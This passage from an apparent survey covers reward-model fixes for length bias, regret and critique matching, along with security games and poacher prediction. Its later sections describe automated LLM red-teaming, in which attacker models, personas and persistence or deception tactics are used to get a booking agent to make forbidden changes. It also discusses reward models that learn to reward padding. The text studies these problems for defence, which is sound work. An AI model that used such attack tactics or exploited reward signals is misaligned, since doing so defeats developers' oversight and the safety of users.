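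In the three-answer cycle, suppose the network cannot tell A from C. It then represents only two kinds of answer, and B wins half its comparisons with the merged pair. Equal scores fit that win rate, so the agreement cost is zero. The embedding loss is 0.057, the gap between 0.693 and 0.637. If a richer network separates A from C, the embedding loss falls to zero, but the network can now represent the cycle, so the agreement cost rises to 0.057.

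The general result assumes that each rater's choices follow the logistic formula, that the developer pools all raters' choices into one score, and that the predicted probabilities stay within set limits. It also assumes that each richer representation keeps every distinction the poorer one made. Under these assumptions, Dong and colleagues prove that as the representation gets richer, a lower bound on the embedding loss never rises and a lower bound on the loss from cycles never falls. The actual loss from cycles could still fall at some steps.

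In experiments with synthetic choices and with people's preferences for jokes and sushi, the total excess penalty was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size. The theorem alone doesn't explain that minimum, because if a richer representation keeps all the old distinctions, the scoring layer need not use the new ones, and the best possible fit can't get worse. The penalty presumably rose at larger sizes because of imperfect fitting or limits on the allowed scores. The safer conclusion is that a larger network cannot remove disagreement among raters.

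### Adjusting for length and style

The simplest structured repair adds the suspected surface features to the formula. Public leaderboards do this when they rank chatbots from votes between pairs of answers. Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbots, offers a ranking that controls for style, and Raheja and Pochhi compare training methods using length-controlled results from another leaderboard, AlpacaEval 2. A typical formula for two chatbots X and Y is

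P(X beats Y) = σ(s_X − s_Y + b·Δℓ + c·Δf)

where s is a chatbot's score, Δℓ is the gap in length and Δf is the gap in formatting, such as the number of headings and lists. Suppose X wins 60% of votes, its answers are 200 words longer, and b is 0.1 per hundred words. The log-odds of a win are 0.41, of which length accounts for 0.20. With equal lengths and formatting, X would win about 55%.

This adjustment assumes that length sways voters but has no value to them. If X's answers are longer because they contain more useful detail, 60% was the right figure and the adjustment penalizes X for being thorough. Wang, Du and colleagues found signs of both cases. As answers got longer, the gold score rose slightly for Qwen chatbots and fell for Llama chatbots, so applying the same length penalty to both would have been wrong for at least one of them.

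An explicit term also covers only the features someone thought to include. In the same experiment, length and eight detectable habits, such as formatting and disclaimers, together accounted for at most half of the unearned score. In the 2024 study of direct methods, correcting for length during training did not eliminate overoptimization and may have made it worse.

### Choosing by regret

Raters sometimes judge part of a task instead of a finished answer, for example a clip of an agent at work. The usual rule adds up the reward in each clip and applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the totals. Knox and colleagues, in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* (2022), proposed that people instead compare how far each clip falls short of the best possible behavior:

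regret = best total from the start − (reward in the clip + best total from its end)

P(A preferred to B) = σ(regret of B − regret of A)

Suppose an agent earns 10 for completing a booking, loses 1 for each question it asks the customer, and needs the answers to three questions before it can book. In clip A, the agent asks one irrelevant question. In clip B, it asks the three necessary ones. The summed rewards are −1 for A and −3 for B, so the usual rule, which compares these sums, predicts that 88% of raters would choose A. The regret rule instead compares how much each clip lowers the best total the agent can reach, which is 7 at the start. After B, the agent can still reach 7, so B's regret is zero. After A, it can reach only 6, so A's regret is 1. The regret rule therefore predicts that 73% would choose B. In experiments, Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's choices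 better than summed reward.

The regret rule assumes that raters know the best way to continue from any point. A rater who doesn't realize that the three questions are necessary may prefer A, and an algorithm using the rule could then infer that she hardly values the booking. The rule makes no difference to ordinary chatbot comparisons, where both answers are complete and respond to the same prompt, because the best totals cancel out, leaving the Bradley-Terry formula.

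### Scores built from separate factors

Another repair gives structure to the score itself. In the model that Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, propose, the score is

r = Σ θᵢ·φᵢ

where θᵢ is how strongly factor i is present in an answer and φᵢ is the factor's weight across all answers. Neither can be negative, and the training procedure favors values near zero, so that only a few factors determine each score. If an answer has factor strengths of 0.9, 0 and 1.2, and the weights are 2, 0.5 and 0.1, its score is 1.8 + 0 + 0.12 = 1.92. The model also estimates how uncertain the strengths and weights are. Duan and colleagues report that it substantially reduced overoptimization and held up better than strong alternatives on unfamiliar data.

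The design assumes that people judge an answer by adding up a few merits. No factor can subtract from the score, so a serious flaw can lower it only if the answer lacks some merit as a result. The design therefore poorly models a rater who rejects an otherwise excellent program because of one security hole, unless the network learns a factor like "secure".

The preference for few factors removes those that contribute little to predicting raters' choices. It is also meant to remove misleading factors, such as length, but it would keep length if it sways raters, because length would then help a lot in predicting their choices. An auditor would also have to test what each factor responds to, as with the features of a sparse autoencoder.

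### Written reasons in place of bare choices

A choice between two answers contains very little information, and a model can get it right for the wrong reason. Generative reward models write a critique of both answers before choosing one. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared such critiques with people's and found that 20% to 30% of correct choices came with flawed critiques, even in leading models. In one example, a model correctly preferred one account of the French Revolution but praised its structure, while the human critic had objected to historical errors in the other.

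The researchers therefore trained models to match people's reasons as well as their choices. A wrong choice earns 0, and a right one earns

reward = 1 + λ·m

where m is 1 if the critique sufficiently matches the main points of a person's critique and 0 otherwise, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Another language model judges the match. On 49 examples that the researchers labeled themselves, the judge they adopted was right 86% of the time with this method, compared with 49% when it assessed critiques without seeing a person's. Two models trained with the extra reward chose more accurately than the same models trained on choices alone. Because written critiques are expensive, the researchers also trained a further model to predict this reward for comparisons that have none.

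Training a reward model to match raters' critiques assumes that the reasons people state are their actual reasons. A rater who likes long answers may sincerely say that she chose one because it was "more thorough". A model trained to match her critique would learn to describe padding as thoroughness, and a developer who read its critiques would see a plausible justification for the same mistake.

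## Models that stand in for human attackers

Red-team proxies stand in for people who want an AI system to fail, unlike reward models and most simulated users, which represent people who mean no harm.

### Finding failures and predicting attackers

Developers use red-team proxies to search for any input that makes the system fail, and to predict what human attackers will try, how often they will succeed and how they will adapt. These two uses are easy to confuse, but only the second requires a model of human behavior.

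*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes automated red-teaming as a way to discover rare failures. A model used for this purpose should find many different failures. It doesn't need to resemble a human attacker, because an input that causes a failure reveals a real fault even if nobody would ever type it.

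Prediction also requires knowing how many people will try each approach. Suppose the booking agent has two weaknesses. Approach A gets a forbidden ticket change 50% of the time, but only one hostile passenger in 1,000 tries it. Approach B works 5% of the time, and 400 in 1,000 try it. Among 1,000 hostile passengers, A would succeed 0.5 times on average and B 20 times. A search would rank A as worse because each attempt is more likely to succeed, but B would lead to 40 times as many forbidden changes.

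The shares can also change suddenly, for example if someone publishes approach A. If a single success could be catastrophic, the developer has to fix both weaknesses even if few people would find them, so search becomes the more important job.

### Security games

Security games are mathematical models of a defender with too few guards for all the targets and an attacker who picks one target. The attacker knows how often guards cover each target, but not where they are at the moment. In Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, the value of target i to the attacker is

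Uᵢ = xᵢ·Pᵢ + (1 − xᵢ)·Rᵢ

Here xᵢ is the probability that a guard covers the target, Rᵢ is the reward for a successful attack, and Pᵢ is the penalty for getting caught, a negative number. If the reward is 8, the penalty is −3 and guards cover the target 59% of the time, the target's value to the attacker is 0.59 × (−3) + 0.41 × 8 = 1.51.

Early systems based on these games, including one at Los Angeles International Airport, assumed that attackers are perfectly rational and always choose the target with the highest value. The quantal response rule instead assumes that attackers choose better targets more often but make mistakes:

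P(attack on i) = e^(λUᵢ) / Σ e^(λUⱼ)

This rule adds a number, λ, to McFadden's formula for commuters to set how closely the attacker's choices follow the values. At λ = 0 the attacker picks at random, and as λ grows the attacker's choices approach perfect rationality.

Suppose λ is 1 and three targets have values of 2, 1 and 0. The defender then guards the first target until its value falls to 0. The table compares three predictions.

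| Prediction | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Quantal response | 67%, 24%, 9% | 21%, 58%, 21% |
| Perfect rationality | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 100%, 0% |
| Past attack frequencies | 67%, 24%, 9% | 67%, 24%, 9% |

If attackers follow quantal response, attacks on the second and third targets more than double, although those targets have not changed. A model fitted only to past attack frequencies does not predict this shift, because its data predate the intervention. Its forecast was perfect before the intervention, but a defender who relied on it afterward would keep guarding the first target while most attackers went to the second.

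The formula itself makes strong assumptions. It keeps the ratio between the attack probabilities of the second and third targets fixed when the first target changes, as it did for drivers and bus passengers in the BART forecast. It also assumes that every attacker attacks something, so guards in the model can only shift attacks to other targets.

Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security*, found signs of both prevention and displacement among poachers in Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. They divided the park into squares and analyzed seven years of patrol records. More patrolling in a square was associated with less poaching there in the next period, while more patrolling in neighboring squares was associated with more. Both patterns held at every time interval or neighborhood size they tried. However, rangers don't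 choose their routes at random, so some of the apparent displacement may occur because they patrol near places where they correctly expect poachers.

### People playing the attacker

Yang and colleagues tested quantal response in an online game with eight gates and three guards. Players saw each gate's reward, penalty and probability of having a guard, then chose one gate to attack. The researchers created seven sets of rewards and penalties and tested ten guarding strategies on each, with at least 80 players per combination.

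On average, 67% of players did not choose the gate with the highest value. A guarding strategy based on quantal response did significantly better than one based on perfect rationality in six of the seven sets, and the two did not differ significantly in the seventh.

Quantal response and perfect rationality always predict the same gate as the most likely target, but quantal response did better because it predicted more accurately how the remaining choices would spread. The distance between predicted and actual shares was about 0.22 for quantal response and 0.76 for perfect rationality. The spread matters because unlikely attacks can cause large losses. In one set, about 10% of players attacked a gate with a reward of 1 and a penalty of 10, which two other strategies had barely guarded.

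A defender can also prepare for mistakes without modeling them. A method called MATCH limits how much the defender can lose when the attacker departs from the best choice, and it had beaten quantal response across more than 100 sets of payoffs. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, responded by changing the theory. They replaced the value Uᵢ with a simple weighted sum, which they fitted to the choices of 33 players:

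score = −9.85·xᵢ + 0.37·Rᵢ + 0.15·Pᵢ

Raising the chance that a target is guarded by ten percentage points lowers its score by 0.985, as much as cutting the reward by 2.7 points. A rational attacker wouldn't combine probabilities and payoffs this way, but the model described people better than ordinary quantal response did. Its predictions were statistically consistent with players' choices in 51 of 100 other sets of payoffs, compared with 8 for quantal response.

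The new strategy significantly outperformed MATCH in 13 of 22 sets of payoffs and did worse in one. When the researchers gave MATCH the same weighted sum and tuned its main setting, the new strategy outperformed it in five sets and did worse in three. Much of the benefit therefore came from a better description of what attracts attackers.

Nguyen and colleagues also recruited 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. The new strategy beat the one based on perfect rationality in all 22 sets, significantly in 19, even though its weights came from ordinary online workers. The experts were only slightly more rational than those workers, with a λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77. With these values, the experts in the three-target example would attack the best target 64% of the time and the workers 60%.

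These experiments are strong evidence that people depart from perfect rationality in this kind of game, and that a defender does better by modeling how they do so. They are weaker evidence about real attackers, because the players knew every probability and payoff exactly and played for small sums, and because Nguyen and colleagues deliberately chose payoffs for which the competing strategies differed.

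### Poachers in a Ugandan park

The main test outside the laboratory also comes from Queen Elizabeth National Park, where rangers record snares, carcasses and other signs of poaching. Nguyen, Sinha and colleagues (2016), in *CAPTURE*, adapted the behavioral approach to these records. Rangers miss many well-hidden snares, so the model, also called CAPTURE, has two layers:

P(rangers find signs) = P(poachers attack) × P(rangers detect the attack)

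The attack layer is a logistic function of a weighted sum. Its inputs include animal density, slope, distance to roads, the current level of patrolling and whether poachers attacked the same place in the previous period.

Given one place where rangers had found signs of poaching and one where they had not, CAPTURE ranked them correctly about 75% of the time, compared with 58% for the weighted-sum model from the laboratory games. But its fitted weights were unstable. For one type of poaching in one season, the weight on patrolling was −0.7 in 2011, −1.78 in 2013 and −17.39 in 2014. Nguyen, Sinha and colleagues take this to mean that patrols affected poachers more in 2014. Alternatively, the data may not have been enough to estimate the weight reliably.

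In *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching*, Kar, Ford and colleagues then compared CAPTURE with INTERCEPT, a set of five decision trees that vote on whether poachers will attack each square kilometer. They trained both models on records from 2003 onward and tested them on the year after those records ended. In the table, precision is the share of flagged squares where rangers recorded an attack, and recall is the share of attacked squares that the model flagged. F1 combines the two, and a perfect score is 1.

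| Test year | Measure | CAPTURE | INTERCEPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Precision | 25% | 37% |
| 2014 | Recall | 39% | 45% |
| 2014 | F1 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| 2015 | Precision | 13% | 63% |
| 2015 | Recall | 63% | 41% |
| 2015 | F1 | 0.21 | 0.49 |

In 2015, rangers who visited 100 squares flagged by CAPTURE, the behavioral model, would have found attacks in 13, compared with 63 for INTERCEPT. That year was a hard test because the method of collecting data had changed. CAPTURE did much worse even though advocates of structured models usually argue that they cope better with such changes.

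### Why the decision trees won

Only 3% of squares in the 2014 test and 7% in the 2015 test had a recorded attack, and some of the others probably contained snares that nobody found. From these records, CAPTURE had to estimate both the probability that poachers attacked a square and the probability that rangers detected an attack, but the records show only the product of the two. If rangers find signs in 9% of squares, poachers may have attacked 90% of squares and rangers detected 10% of the attacks, or poachers may have attacked 30% and rangers detected 30% of the attacks. CAPTURE was fitted to predict what rangers would find, so errors in one estimate could cancel errors in the other. It sometimes predicted that poachers were almost certain to attack 80% of the park.

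Some of CAPTURE's assumptions also fitted poorly. Its weighted sum gives a road the same effect everywhere, whereas a decision tree can make roads matter only where there are many animals. CAPTURE also assumes that poachers respond to current patrols, which they may not know about. Kar and colleagues tested one version that used the previous period's patrols instead and another that penalized places that are hard to reach. Both scored below the original in both years.

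The result doesn't show that learned models beat behavioral ones in general. In the 2014 test, three standard learning methods scored below CAPTURE's 0.31. A single decision tree scored 0.20, and a support vector machine and boosted trees scored 0.13 each. Kar and colleagues compared 41 models in 193 variants and reported the comparison of voting rules on the test data, so INTERCEPT's lead may be partly due to selection.

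Although INTERCEPT came from the black-box approach, it was also easier to audit than CAPTURE. Each of its predictions comes from at most five rules, which a conservation expert could check to see if they were reasonable, whereas a CAPTURE prediction depends on many weights at once.

In a field test, rangers spent a month patrolling two areas of about nine square kilometers each, where patrols had been rare and INTERCEPT predicted attacks. They found a poached elephant, a roll of elephant snares, ten antelope snares and one active snare. They made 25 findings in total, compared with a historical average of 2.28 a month in and around those areas, though 19 were signs of trespassing such as litter and ashes.

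The rangers succeeded in finding snares, but the test is weak evidence for the model. Rangers who search a neglected area for a month will find more than before, whatever the reason they were sent there. Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, call the trial inconclusive because it had no control group. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes a better test, in which rangers visited 27 areas over eight months without focusing only on those the project's model rated as dangerous. Xu, Gholami and colleagues found this test more convincing and ran further tests in two other parks, in Uganda and Cambodia, covering areas of high, medium and low predicted risk. They report that the model's predictive power carried over to these parks.

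These trials tested whether a learned model could rank places by risk. They didn't include patrols to places chosen by CAPTURE, and they didn't test which kind of model better predicts where poachers go after patrols move. The three-target example favors structured models for that prediction, but the field comparison doesn't settle the question. Later work on the same park uses both approaches. Xu, Gholami and colleagues give a learned model the previous period's patrols as an input, while Xu, Perrault and colleagues plan patrols using a short logistic equation with explicit terms for deterrence and displacement.

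### Language models as attackers

Security games need a list of targets, but people who attack a chatbot don't choose from a list, and a successful attack is often one the defender didn't know was possible. This makes quantal response hard to apply, and developers mostly use language models as proxies for human attackers instead.

Some researchers have tried to bring explicit psychology to computer security. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025) describes an inverse model of people who break into networks. The model compares an intruder's actions with those expected under five biases, including loss aversion and the sunk cost fallacy. Its builders set some of the probabilities by expert judgment and acknowledge that these need more research.

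Language models already compete with people at finding attacks. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared automated and manual attempts on the same challenges, and automation had the higher success rate on most of them. Automation did best on challenges that required systematic exploration, while people sometimes did better on those that required creativity. However, in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), human testers in a competition with over 500 participants succeeded in every scenario they were given. It is hard to rank people against programs from such results, because people differ in skill and a human attempt costs far more than an automated one.

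Success also depends on which system the proxy attacks. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. If a developer improves the product but keeps the same proxy, the success rate may fall because the proxy is now less capable than the product, and the developer may mistake this for an improvement in safety. Human attackers may not fall behind in the same way, especially if they use the latest models.

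Training a proxy attacker helps most with goals like those in its training data. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that training raised an attacker model's success rate from 34% to 85% on such goals, but only from 21% to 29% on unfamiliar ones. A developer who saw only the 85% figure would overestimate how well the proxy covers new kinds of misuse.

### The range of attacks

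An attacker model may achieve a high success rate by repeating one approach. Beutel and colleagues observed that earlier methods usually produced attacks that were either varied or effective, but not both, and rewarded their own attacker for differing from its past attempts. The problem persists in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, where successful attacks from the untrained model were slightly more varied than those from the best trained ones. An extra reward for variety sometimes helped but made training unstable. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) argues for tracking the distribution of attacks alongside their success rate.

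Models can devise types of attack that add to those devised by people. In *AutoRedTeamer* (2025), an automated system succeeded 75% of the time with types devised by people and 78% with types it had devised itself. It did better with both, succeeding 82% or 86% of the time (the paper contains both figures), so the two sets were not interchangeable.

*Beyond Automation* (2026), a study of professional security testing, shows more directly what people and models each contribute. It compared 20 matched pairs of testers, with one member of each pair allowed to use a language model. In 18 pairs, the tester with the model scored higher and found more flaws. The two groups had 46 findings in common, and another 58 came only from testers with a model. The assisted group missed 16 findings, about a quarter of what the unassisted group found, including ten of high severity and one critical.

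This study compared assisted people with unassisted people, so it doesn't show what a model would find alone. It does suggest that developers should be careful about which attackers a proxy represents. Many real attackers will have a language model's help, so records of unaided attackers may already be unrepresentative.

### Do personas help?

A developer can tell a proxy to attack as a particular kind of person, such as a political strategist or a stay-at-home parent. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) tested this on six target models. Personas of expert red-teamers raised the attack success rate in every condition, though one fixed expert could reduce the variety of attacks. Fixed personas of everyday users did not consistently raise success, but some of them increased variety. Personas the system generated to suit each case improved the combination of success and variety for both experts and everyday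 users.

The earlier *PersonaTeaming* (2025) found that attacks using only generated personas of everyday users were more varied but less successful than attacks using no persona. The lower success rate is a drawback when searching for attacks, but it might be an improvement when predicting what everyday users will do, since most of them are not skilled attackers. To tell, the developer would need to compare it with how often real everyday users succeed.

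A persona, like the instruction "act frustrated" given to a simulated customer, also has no defined effect. The 2025 paper cautions that personas are still far from real human expertise and experience and can be stereotypical. Personas add useful variety to a search, but there is little reason so far to treat a persona's attacks as a prediction of what such a person would do.

### Testing a proxy's predictions

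There is little evidence on how well language models predict what human attackers do. Comparisons of people and models mostly measure how often attacks succeed and how much they vary. They reveal little about which approaches people try first, when people give up, or what they do after a developer blocks one approach.

A developer could test this by having people attack a system before and after adding a safeguard. Suppose that 60% of attacks on the booking agent initially rely on persistence, 30% on deception and 10% on gaps in the policy. After the developer makes the agent firmer, the shares become 20%, 55% and 25%. A proxy that matched the old mix perfectly and kept producing it would have a total variation distance of 0.4 from the new mix. If a proxy predicted the shift, it would help the developer choose defenses.

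With 400 independent attempts, the developer could measure a share of 30% to within about 4.5 percentage points. But one person's attempts tend to resemble one another, so 400 attempts by ten people would be much less informative than one attempt by each of 400 people. The testers would also have to resemble the attackers the developer expects, and hired professionals and competition volunteers may not.
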